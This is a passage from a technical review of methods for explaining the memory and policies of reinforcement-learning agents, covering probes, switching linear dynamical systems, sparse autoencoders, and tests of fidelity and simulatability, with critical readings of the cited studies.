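When the memory has only one dimension, a single plot called a phase portrait can show its full update rule. The horizontal axis is the current value, the vertical axis is the change at the next step, and each input has its own curve. For the correct Tiger agent, every growl gives a flat line, because it adds the same amount whatever the log-odds are. For the forgetful agent, the lines slope downwards. The line for a growl of 0.19 crosses zero at 3.93, where the log-odds stop rising, so this agent never reaches a threshold of 4.

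Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, drew such portraits for networks of one to four units fitted to individual animals' choices. Their horizontal axis shows the log-odds of choosing one action over another, which is a preference, not a belief. In one task, monkeys chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often until the two switched without warning. A Bayesian agent treats a missing reward for one option as evidence for the other. In the network fitted to one monkey, a missing reward instead moved the preference towards indifference, as in simpler learning models.

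They also trained a larger network by reward on a task in which each choice usually led to one of two states whose chances of reward changed over time. Its phase portrait closely resembled that of an agent doing Bayesian inference with one variable. This is the nearest real parallel to the one-axis explanation of Tiger, and it corrected an earlier reading of such agents as planning with a learned model of the task. The match was not exact, because the same preference and input led to a range of changes, which appeared as parallel lines. Something else in the agent's history was affecting its memory, so one axis did not capture the whole rule.

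With two variables, the plot for each input becomes a field of arrows. Ji-An and colleagues used such a plot to discover that after an unrewarded choice, a monkey's value for the chosen option drifted towards its value for the other option. When they added this drift to a standard learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did.

Plots stop being useful beyond two or three variables. A field with 20 points along each axis has 400 arrows in two dimensions and 160,000 in four. Plotting two variables at a time doesn't solve this, because two memories that share a point on the plot may differ in the other variables and move in different directions. Sussillo and Barak could plot their 1,000-unit network in three dimensions because three principal components were enough to separate its eight attractors. A network that remembered 20 signs in the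 same way would have about a million attractors.

For larger memories, Ji-An and colleagues therefore use equations that predict the change in each variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of the current values. With $d$ variables, this takes $d(d+1)$ coefficients for each kind of input, which is 20 for four variables and 420 for twenty. The number of coefficients is a practical problem because the networks that best predicted people's choices had 5 to 20 units. The coefficients are readable if most are close to zero, but a linear equation can still miss thresholds and other sudden changes in the rule.

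### What a probe can miss

A probe can find only a quantity that someone has thought to look for. Suppose a Tiger agent also counts how many times it has listened, and opens a door after listening 20 times, whatever its belief. A probe for the log-odds could score a perfect 1 without detecting the counter.

The correct beliefs that the probe is supposed to find are also hard to obtain, and nobody can calculate them for the tasks where an explanation would be most useful. Lambrechts needed a model of each environment, and the most complex hidden state in those tests was a position on a map with an unknown direction. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the true beliefs in all their experiments, and they call finding beliefs without this knowledge the pivotal next step.

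A simulator partly solves this problem because it stores the true hidden state even when the belief is intractable, so a researcher can train the probe to predict that state. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given the agent's history. If the hidden state is discrete and its label is a one-hot vector, this average is exactly the belief. A probe trained on these labels can therefore approximate the belief without anyone calculating it, if the memory contains the belief in a form the probe can read.

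The researcher can also look for signs of a missing quantity. In the Tiger example, if the agent took different actions at moments with the same log-odds, that would show it uses another quantity, and comparing those moments might lead the researcher to the counter. The parallel lines in the reward-trained agent's phase portrait revealed a missing influence in this way.

Some methods don't need the correct answers. Piotrowski and colleagues saw the Mess3 fractal by plotting principal components, although they needed the true beliefs to recognise it. The drift that Ji-An and colleagues found in monkeys was absent from the more than 30 standard models they had tested. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest sparse dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, but a person still has to work out what each direction means. Methods that favour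 large variations can miss a small but important quantity, or pick out irrelevant ones like those that remained in Lambrechts's agents.

When the hidden state is continuous, a probe trained on the true state also misses the shape of the agent's belief, because it recovers only the average. In the harder version of Mountain Hike, suppose the agent knows where it started but hasn't yet learned anything from the altitude. After ten steps forward, it could be north, south, east or west of the start, depending on which way it was facing. A perfect probe for its average position would give the starting point, even though the agent is almost certainly somewhere else.

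## Can categories and continuous quantities be combined in one explanation?

For the lost agent in Mountain Hike, a category for the direction it is facing, with a position for each direction, describes the belief much better than an average position does. This description takes 11 numbers (three probabilities and four pairs of coordinates), which a person can plot on a map.

A combined explanation uses a category for the regime, such as whether a robot's gripper is touching an object, and a few continuous quantities for the situation within it. This could help where either fails alone. The grid for four hidden numbers had 160,000 cells. If the numbers instead follow a linear rule within each regime, three regimes need 60 coefficients, 20 per rule, plus a description of the boundaries between them. A single smooth rule handles sudden changes badly, such as a ball either stopping at the edge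 of a table or falling, but a boundary between two regimes can lie exactly at that edge.

### Switching linear dynamical systems

The classical model of this kind is the switching linear dynamical system. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe it with a regime $z_t$, which takes one of $K$ values, and a list of continuous quantities $x_t$. With $o_t$ for the observation, the model is

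$$z_{t+1} \sim \pi_{z_t}, \qquad x_{t+1} = A_{z_{t+1}} x_t + b_{z_{t+1}} + v_t, \qquad o_t = C x_t + d + w_t$$

The first rule draws the next regime from a table of probabilities, using the row for the current regime. The second updates the continuous quantities with the matrix $A$ and the constants $b$ that belong to the new regime. The third produces an observation from the continuous quantities. The terms $v_t$ and $w_t$ are random noise, and both $z$ and $x$ are hidden.

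The sledge on ice and snow fits this description. Its speed is $x$, and $A$ is 0.9 on ice and 0.5 on snow. These two numbers are easy to read, but the exact belief about the speed soon becomes unmanageable, so a short description of the environment doesn't guarantee a short description of the agent's beliefs about it.

In the classical model, the next regime depends only on the current one. If ice continues with probability 0.9 at each step, a stretch of ice lasts ten steps on average wherever the sledge is, so the model can't learn that the snow begins at the 100-metre mark. Linderman and colleagues therefore let the continuous quantities influence the switch through

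$$\nu_{t+1} = R_{z_t} x_t + r_{z_t}$$

With two regimes, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\nu})$. With more, the model goes through the regimes in a fixed order, and each entry of $\nu$ sets the probability of stopping at that regime. If $x$ includes the sledge's position $p$ in metres, and $\nu = 5(p - 100)$ for snow, the probability of snow is 0.7% at 99 metres and 99.3% at 101 metres. A reader can see from the formula that the change happens around 100 metres.

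To test this version, Linderman and colleagues simulated 10,000 steps of a point circling an oval track under four regimes. The model received ten noisy mixtures of the point's two coordinates. It recovered the four regimes and the track, though the track was rotated because the data don't determine the direction of the axes. The classical model can also identify regimes in a recording, but when the researchers used it to generate new data, it changed regimes at moments unrelated to the point's position and no longer produced regular laps.

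They also fitted 30 regimes to the movements of five basketball players in one game. They picked out five by hand and named them, including a drive towards the hoop that LeBron James used most often. The model found the regimes without labels, but a person still had to look at each one to say what it was.

### Switching models of recurrent networks

The same kind of model can describe how a recurrent network updates its memory vector. Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point analysis gives a linear approximation near each fixed point, but it doesn't specify which approximation to use at a given moment. The approximation's errors also accumulate, so researchers often use it to predict only one step ahead. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) addresses both problems by training the network and its linear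 approximation together.

Let $F(h,u)$ be the network's rule for updating its memory vector $h$ on input $u$. The linear description has its own memory vector $a$, and a small additional network $E$ chooses the point $e_t$ around which to approximate:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(a_{t-1} - e_t) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(u_t - u^*)$$

The first derivative is a table of how strongly each entry of the old memory vector affects each entry of the new one. The second does the same for the inputs, and $u^*$ is a typical input, usually zero. Both derivatives are taken at $e_t$, so when $e_t$ moves to another fixed point, the linear rule changes with it. Training minimises

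$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{network}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{linear}} + \lambda_3 \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t,u^*)\rVert^2 + \lambda_4 \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2$$

The first two terms make the network and the linear description each perform the task. The third moves the chosen points towards fixed points of the network, and the fourth keeps the two memory vectors close.

One of their tasks comes close to the ideal combination of a category and a number. The network receives two noisy signals, and a separate context input determines which one it should add up. After training, the fixed points formed one line for each context. The context is the category, and the position along the line is the running total, much like the log-odds in Tiger with loudness. The memory keeps its value along the line, and disturbances in all other directions die out quickly.

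In both this task and one that required remembering three signs, the linear description had much less error over whole trials than the standard method had when predicting a single step. But joint training can change the network it is meant to explain. In the memory task, the jointly trained network had eight fixed points, one for each combination of signs, while an ordinarily trained network had a different arrangement. When Smith and colleagues started from the ordinary network's weights, joint training moved it to the eight-point arrangement. The resulting network is easier to describe, which is useful when building an agent, but anyone using this method to explain an agent already in use would be describing a different network.

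Smith and colleagues also applied the method to a model of 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through mazes. The same linear rule applied at every step of every trial, so this model needed no categories. None of their tests involved an agent trained by reward, and in the two-signal task the network received the context as an input. An agent with a hidden regime would also have to infer which line it should be on.

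### On/off patterns and magnitudes

A sparse code also combines discrete and continuous information. Its on/off pattern shows which entries are above zero, and its magnitudes show by how much. Kuang and colleagues tested whether a world model would use the pattern for the regime and the magnitudes for the situation within it. Their world model, LpWM, encodes each image as a sparse code and predicts the next code from recent codes and the action. Training minimises

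$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{t+1})$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted code and $z_{t+1}$ the code of the actual next image. Without $\mathcal{R}$, the model could give every image the same code and predict perfectly. $\mathcal{R}$ compares the distribution of the codes with a target distribution in which many entries are exactly zero, so it keeps the codes both varied and sparse.

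The clearest test is a simulated room called Piecewise, which is divided into four or nine zones. Each zone adds its own constant push to the agent's movement, so the room is a switching linear system with known regimes. The researchers encoded 400 positions and compared the on/off patterns using the Jaccard index, the number of entries active in both patterns divided by the number active in at least one. Patterns from the same zone were similar, and the similarity fell sharply at the zone boundaries. This happened even when the images didn't show the zones, so the model must have learned the boundaries from how the agent moved.

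Linear probes identified the zone from the pattern alone with 94% to 99% accuracy, as accurately as from the full code. They predicted the agent's position more accurately from the magnitudes than from the pattern. In the room with four zones, planning with sparse codes reached randomly placed goals 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for LeWM, a similar world model whose codes have no zeros. With nine zones, the success rates were closer, at 58.7% and 50.0%.

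The benefit of sparse codes depended on the predictor in PushT, a harder task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The table shows the difference in success rate between sparse codes and LeWM's codes.

| Predictor | Gain from sparse codes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Linear, latest code only | None; both fail |
| Linear, latest three codes | 11–23 |
| The same with one nonlinear step | 24–57 |
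| The same with coefficients that depend on the code | 36–45 |
| Transformer with one or six layers | About the same success |

Kuang and colleagues trained each version with one random seed and evaluated planning on 50 trajectories. A success rate near 50% on 50 trajectories has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so most of these gains are too large to be sampling noise in the evaluation. But with only one seed per version, we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

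A simpler predictor may still be unreadable to a person. Even with the shortest codes, which have 384 entries, the linear predictor over three codes has about 590,000 coefficients. The codes are also less sparse than their name suggests, with between 28% and 63% of entries active in the PushT and Wall experiments. Even with 28% active, a 384-entry code has about 10⁹⁷ possible patterns. A person needs a probe, or a map like the one of the 400 positions, to recognise that many different patterns belong to the same zone.

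### What the pattern follows

Sparsity alone doesn't determine which regime the pattern will represent. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Kuang and colleagues expected the pattern to change when the gripper touched the cube. Instead, it changed mostly when the arm moved. They then added a penalty for changes in the code between consecutive images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TJ} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(z_{t,i},\,z_{t+1,i})}{\sum_i \max(z_{t,i},\,z_{t+1,i})}$$

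averaged over all pairs of consecutive images. The fraction is a version of the Jaccard index that also takes account of the magnitudes, so training can adjust it gradually. The table shows how strongly changes in the on/off pattern correlated with three events.

| Event | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the arm | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Motion of the cube | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Contact with the gripper | 0.05 | 0.61 |

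(The paper also gives the first figure for cube motion as 0.21.) The penalty made the pattern much more informative about contact without lowering planning success. But the goals were only 25 steps ahead, which may have made the task too easy to reveal a loss. A correlation of 0.61 means contact accounts for about 37% of the variation in how much the pattern changes. The figures also concern only changes in the pattern, so the correlation could be high even if every contact produced a different new pattern and no pattern meant "in contact".

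These codes describe observed images, and in Piecewise the image shows the position that determines the zone. PushT has a small hidden state, because one image doesn't show velocity, but Kuang and colleagues handle this by giving the predictor the latest three codes. An experiment on hidden regimes could randomly change each zone's push between episodes. The agent would then have to infer the push from its own movements and remember it, and researchers could check whether a sparse memory stores the push in its on/off pattern.

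### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for a sparse code in an agent that is already trained. A sparse autoencoder turns the agent's activations $h$ into a longer list $z$ of mostly zeros, then rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i z_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active entries in proportion to their size. Each entry of $z$ is a feature whose direction in the activation space is given by a column of $W_d$. An active feature can take any positive value, whereas Koul and colleagues' autoencoders rounded each unit to one of three values.

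Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on an agent with a hidden state. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets according to one of two rules, chosen at random for each episode. The first rule puts squares in bucket 2 and circles in bucket 0, while the second puts squares in bucket 0 and circles in bucket 1. The agent is never told the rule, only whether the game accepted or rejected each move. No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so a sensible agent tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move.

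The agent is a transformer that receives up to eight earlier rounds. It learned first from a script's successful moves, then from reward. In the episodes the researchers examined, it followed the strategy of trying one rule and then switching. One of the autoencoder's features was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square into bucket 2, which is right only under the first rule.

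To measure this more generally, Tan and colleagues selected features with a precision of at least 80% for a concept, where precision is the share of decisions activating the feature in which the concept was present. They then calculated the share of decisions with the concept that activated at least one selected feature. This was 100% for the four buckets and 78.5% for the four shapes.

The perfect score for buckets is less impressive for two reasons. First, when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average. If each bucket accounts for a quarter of the moves, those features were also active in nearly a third of the moves where it chose another bucket. Second, the training loss included a term for predicting the agent's action scores from $z$, which encourages features for buckets.

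Features that are active at random can also score well on this measure. The autoencoder has more than 8,700 features. If each were active in one of 10,000 recorded decisions, picked at random, about 2,175 would be active on a decision from a bucket chosen a quarter of the time. Each of these would be 100% precise, and together they would cover about 58% of that bucket's decisions, if the same recordings were used to select and score them. This is an extreme case, but it shows why the scores need a random baseline, which Tan and colleagues don't report. An autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the agent would be another useful comparison.

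The scores also measure the agent's choices, not its estimate of the hidden rule. That estimate needs only three memory values, for "unknown", "first rule" and "second rule", so a small transition graph could explain the same strategy. Tan and colleagues list the use of two closely related rules as a limitation. Their result shows that sparse features can reveal a strategy for dealing with a hidden category, but it doesn't test the features' magnitudes, which would matter if the rule contained a continuous quantity.

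### How reliable are the features?

Most evaluations of sparse autoencoders concern language models, where nobody knows the correct features, so researchers rely on indirect measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, a widely used collection. In one test, he evaluated the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The last column of the table shows how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

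| What the measure tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately a probe classifies text using five features, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Whether a language model can predict activity from a written label | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Whether removing 500 features corrects a biased probe | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Whether removing 50 features damages only the intended probe | 0.094 | 0.083 |

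The smallest reliable difference on the last measure is nearly as large as the score itself. With 500 features removed, the last two measures also gave lower scores the longer the autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse.

Chanin then compared four similar autoencoders, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures could tell the four apart with confidence, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. On several others, a different autoencoder scored best in each of the three training runs. The most reliable measure of whether features match concepts was the probe with 113 datasets, and Chanin suggests that its larger collection of datasets and better-tuned probes could be a model for the others. His results are strong evidence against choosing between similar autoencoders based on small differences in score. They don't show that the features are useless,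 and the best measures could distinguish very different autoencoders.

The features also depend on how the researcher scales the activations. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last step of a network, which turns activations into scores for the possible outputs. This step can amplify some directions far more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. An autoencoder trained on the scores therefore concentrates on the first direction.

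They tested this on synthetic data made by adding two of 16 known directions at a time. The score is the average cosine similarity between the known directions and the ones the autoencoder found, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the amplification raised the score from 0.50 to 0.84 when the known directions came from the space before amplification, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they came from the space after it. The autoencoder received the same information each time, so neither scaling is better in general.

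Xiao and Wilson also developed a diagnostic, computed from the data, that predicted which scaling would work better in new synthetic tests of the same kind. For real networks, the original space is unknown. In all 18 comparisons on language models, removing the amplification gave better reconstruction when measured without amplification, but keeping it gave better reconstruction of the output scores in 17 of them. Xiao and Wilson mention earlier comparisons with random baselines as another reason to test why a method appears to work. Researchers who study agents in a simulator have an advantage because they can compare the features with the true hidden state.

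### How a smooth quantity becomes many features

A sparse autoencoder can make one continuous quantity look like many categories, but it doesn't have to if the quantity lies along a straight line in activation space. For the log-odds in Tiger, two features are enough, one for each sign, and the magnitude of the active feature gives the value.

A compass heading is different because it returns to its starting point. An agent might store the heading $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that all headings lie on a circle of radius 1. Each feature has a fixed direction, so changing its magnitude only moves the reconstruction towards or away from the circle's centre. If only one of $n$ evenly spaced features is active at a time, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/n)$. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 then requires 63 features, spaced about 6 degrees apart, each of which might be active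 for the headings nearest its direction.

If two features can be active together, four are enough to reconstruct every heading exactly, but the penalty on magnitudes still favors using more. With four features, a heading of 45 degrees needs two magnitudes of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The largest total is 1.08 with eight evenly spaced features and 1.02 with 16. Training can therefore lower the loss by dividing the circle among more features.

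The same can happen with any quantity that follows a curve, such as the payload in Reale and Russell's experiments if its curve bends through several dimensions. The number of features needed grows exponentially with the number of curved dimensions, much as the number of cells in a grid does. To represent every direction in three-dimensional space with one active feature at a time, the autoencoder needs at least about 1,600 features for the same error of 0.05.

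A reader who saw only the features might conclude that the agent distinguishes 63 kinds of heading, when it actually uses one smooth quantity. The overlap between on/off patterns can help distinguish real regimes from a smooth curve that the features divide up. Along a smooth curve, the overlap decreases in much the same way throughout, whereas with real regimes the patterns stay similar over a wide range and then change abruptly. Kuang and colleagues found such abrupt changes at the known boundaries in Piecewise, which is better evidence for regimes than an accurate probe alone.

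### Named quantities with an unlabelled remainder

Someone who already knows which quantities matter can train the agent to predict them. Lanier, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks where the true state is available during training, for example from a simulator, but not afterwards. One network, $g$, predicts the named quantities from recent observations, and a policy chooses an action from the predictions. They train both at once with

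$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{S}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $L_{\text{S}}$ measures the errors in the predicted quantities. The labels may leave out something the agent needs, so a second version adds $K$ numbers that have no labels and learn only from $L_{\text{RL}}$. (This $K$ is unrelated to the number of categories.)

Lanier and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks, using short series of images as observations. The named quantities include velocities, which a single image doesn't show. In Acrobot, the agent without unlabelled numbers learned about as well as one that received the true state. In Mountain Car, the agent without unlabelled numbers did worse than an ordinary agent trained from reward alone, and adding two unlabelled numbers helped. In most of the other tasks, adding unlabelled numbers made little difference.

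When such an agent fails, a researcher can compare the predicted quantities with the true ones to see whether the estimate or the decision was wrong. The policy also learns to cope with imperfect predictions. When Lanier and colleagues instead trained a policy on the true state first and connected it to the predictions later, it nearly always worked poorly.

To measure how easy the agents are to interpret, they compared errors in the estimated state. In Acrobot, the mean squared error was 0.78 for their agent and 16,260 for an ordinary agent whose internal list had the same length. This exaggerates the difference because nothing in the ordinary agent's training puts the quantities in the right order or units. If its list contained the velocity multiplied by 100, the error could still be very large. A linear probe would have been a fairer comparison.

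The method also assumes that the recent observations determine the named quantities. If they don't, a single prediction can be a misleading average, as in Mountain Hike. Lanier and colleagues note that $g$ could output a distribution instead, though they don't use one in their experiments.

The unlabelled numbers weaken the explanation because the policy can base its decisions on them. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure how much each decision depends on them. Counting the unlabelled numbers is a poor guide, because a single number stored with ordinary computer precision can distinguish more than a million values, enough to record which of 20 doors are locked.

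One possible measure is the information that the remainder $m$ adds about the action $a$ when the named quantities $\hat s$ are already known:

$$I(a; m \mid \hat s)$$

In a task with three actions, this is at most 1.58 bits, and it is zero if the remainder adds no information. But zero doesn't prove that the policy ignores the remainder, because training might put a second copy of the velocity there, and the policy might use that copy instead of the labelled value. The copy would add no information, but changing the labelled velocity would not change how the agent behaves.

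Swapping the inputs avoids this problem. A researcher can keep the labelled quantities from one moment, insert the unlabelled numbers from another, and count how often the action changes, then repeat the test keeping the unlabelled numbers and swapping the labelled quantities. Mountain Car would be a good place to start, because the unlabelled numbers improved the agent's performance there. If the moments when swapping the unlabelled numbers changes the action have something in common, a person could name it and add it to the labels.

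## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the agent and readable by a person?

An agent might play Tiger with a growl of varying loudness by the exact rule, opening a door once the log-odds pass 4 in either direction. A short summary of this agent could use the three-value rule from Nishimori and colleagues' Tiger graph, which says that the agent opens the opposite door when it hears the same side twice in a row. Anyone can apply this rule after one reading. But the log-odds can pass 4 after one loud growl or stay far below it after two faint ones. Given the probabilities of the growls, the summary predicts the wrong action 19% of the time after the first growl. If the agent hasn't opened a door by the second growl, the summary's prediction after that growl is wrong 30% of the time.

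A larger machine could divide the log-odds from −4 to 4 into 1,000 equal intervals, with a node for each. Rounding then shifts the log-odds by at most 0.004 per growl, so over the first ten growls the machine gets fewer than 1% of the actions wrong. But a growl can have any loudness, so every node can lead to every other, and the graph has about a million arrows, too many for a person to follow.

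An explanation's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the agent's behaviour when run as a model. The summary is readable but has low fidelity, while the large machine has high fidelity but isn't readable. The one-line formula for the log-odds has both qualities, so they don't always conflict, but a researcher has to test for each separately.

### Return, actions and trajectories

Researchers can test fidelity in several ways, and each can miss something.

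| Test | What the researcher compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Average total reward when the explanation chooses the actions | Different rules that earn the same reward |
| Agreement on actions | The predicted and actual action at each recorded step | Rare actions that decide the outcome |
| Agreement over trajectories | Whole sequences of actions, with the explanation updating its own memory | Situations that the recordings lack |
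| Intervention | Predicted and actual changes in behaviour after an edit to the agent's memory | Quantities that nobody edited |

Return is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the agent. In the original Tiger problem, suppose agent A opens the right door once it has heard the tiger on the left two more times than on the right, but waits for a lead of three for the right before it opens the left door. Agent B does the reverse. Both earn the same on average because the problem is symmetric. A graph of agent A, used to explain agent B, would therefore match B's average return exactly but predict the wrong action every time the lead reached two.

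Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks on standard control tasks. In Lunar Lander, the tree earned 233 on average, while the network it imitated earned only 149. They suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The tree is better at landing the vehicle, but a difference this large means it can't be choosing the same actions as the network throughout.

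They then removed branches from the trees, checking the return after each cut. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the average return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Returns varied widely around these averages, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The procedure selects trees that perform well, so it can keep one that lands differently from the agent.

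Agreement on actions tests the explanation more directly. If the agent takes action $a_t$ at step $t$ and the explanation predicts $\hat a_t$, the agreement over $N$ steps is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_t = a_t]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. This score can be high for a useless explanation. In the original Tiger problem, an agent that waits for a lead of three listens 4.24 times on average and then opens one door. The explanation "it always listens" therefore matches 81% of its actions, although it never predicts the opening of a door. Scoring each type of action separately would reveal this.

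An explanation that matches the agent at most single steps can also fail over a whole episode. If it is right at 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it predicts all of a 100-step episode correctly only 37% of the time. When the explanation includes memory, its errors are usually not independent, because one wrong arrow can put it in the wrong node for many steps. A researcher who resets the explanation to the agent's actual node after every step won't see these runs of errors.

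The abstract policy graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) show how errors arise over several steps. Each node groups many environment states, and the probability on each arrow is an average over the group. To predict several steps ahead, Topin and Veloso assume that the next node depends only on the current node and the action, which they call a simplifying assumption. Suppose Heaven/Hell had two junctions requiring the same turn, and a graph merged the two worlds. The graph would correctly give each turn a probability of 50% at each junction, but it would also give "left, then right" a probability of 25%, although the agent never does this.

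An explanation that chooses its own actions may reach situations that the agent rarely visits. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared two ways of training a simple policy to copy a neural network. Behaviour cloning trains the copy on the states that the network visits. DAgger also lets the copy act and records what the network would have done in the states the copy reaches. Copies trained with DAgger earned more reward on classic control tasks and simulated robots, probably because they had learned what to do after their own mistakes. A test of fidelity should therefore include situations outside the agent's usual path, at least if the explanation is supposed to show what the agent would do there.

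### Changing the represented state

An intervention tests whether the agent uses the quantity that an explanation attributes to it. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the agent's memory vector that separates "heaven on the left" from "heaven on the right".

1. Choose a moment in the corridor when the memory represents "left", and use the explanation to predict that the agent will turn right if the memory represents "right" instead.
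2. Change the memory vector along the probe's direction only, and keep the rest of the vector and the observation as they were.
3. Let the agent continue to the junction and record its turn.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size, to see how often any disturbance would alter the turn.

Replacing the whole memory vector would be a weaker test of the explanation. The agent would probably turn the other way, but anything in the vector could be the cause. The test is hardly necessary for Nishimori and colleagues' agent, because its graph already shows what it does for each recorded pair of internal state and observation.

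A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one. An edit can fail even when the agent uses the information, because the network keeps a second copy elsewhere or because the edited vector is unlike any that the network normally produces.

### The belief–action gap

Even an accurate account of what an agent estimates may not explain what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid. At every step, it received the whole grid as text and was told whether it had the key, so the experiment tests how the model uses information about its situation, not whether it can infer a hidden state.

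Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They multiplied the three sets of probabilities and removed impossible combinations to get an estimated belief $\hat q$ over 142 states. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from choices, to estimate a value $g(s)$ for each state $s$, such that the model's actions tended to lead to states with higher values.

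If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $T(s,a)$ and the model actually takes action $a_t$, the belief–action gap is

$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\,[g(T(s,a))] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\,[g(T(s,a_t))]$$

The gap is zero if the model takes the best action according to its estimated belief and values. The researchers measured the gap twice, once when they made the model answer immediately and once after it had written out its reasoning.

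| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key read correctly, new states | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door read correctly, new states | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position read correctly, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position read to within one cell, new states | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Gap, decisions where every probe was right | 0.514 | 0.288 |

A gap of 0.467 in these units means that the fitted values make the best action roughly 1.6 times as likely as the one taken. After reasoning, the ratio is about 1.3. The model's actions became more consistent with its estimated belief, although the probes read its position less accurately. The gap was no smaller for decisions where every probe was right, so errors in the estimated state don't seem to explain the gap. However, nearly all of those decisions came from grid states on which the researchers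 had trained the probes.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the values are uncertain too. On new states, the values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among four actions would give 25%. The model also chose its actions partly at random, which creates a gap even if the beliefs and values are correct. Okcu and colleagues describe the values as inferred preferences, not the model's true value function.

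Other results support their main conclusion without depending on the gap. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. The researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state while it was reasoning. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases.

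Okcu and colleagues could read information from a model's activations, but usually couldn't change its behaviour by editing them. A readout could predict fairly well how decided the model was from the activations of up to 12 recent tokens (words or parts of words). Pushing these activations in a direction associated with another action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing them with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-ranked action was correct changed its choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, with the lowest rate when the model was most certain. Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information in its activations.

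An explanation therefore needs both the estimate and the rule that turns it into an action. In Tiger, one agent might open a door at a lead of two while another waits for a lead of three. When the lead is two, both have the same belief of 0.970, but the first opens a door and the second listens. A perfect probe for the belief would not reveal this difference.

### Could a person step through the policy?

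Simulatability is how easily a person can work out what a policy will do. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the effort of calculating one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree may need only five yes-or-no tests to choose an action, even if reading all its branches would take an hour.

They estimated both kinds of effort without human participants. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands for the effort of one calculation, and the size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. For a fair comparison, they first translated every policy into plain Python, with each arithmetic operation written out. One of these programs is for Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. The program calculates a score for each action from the position $p$ and the velocity $v$:

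$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{no push} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. At velocity 0.02, they are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. After a few such calculations, a person can see that the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

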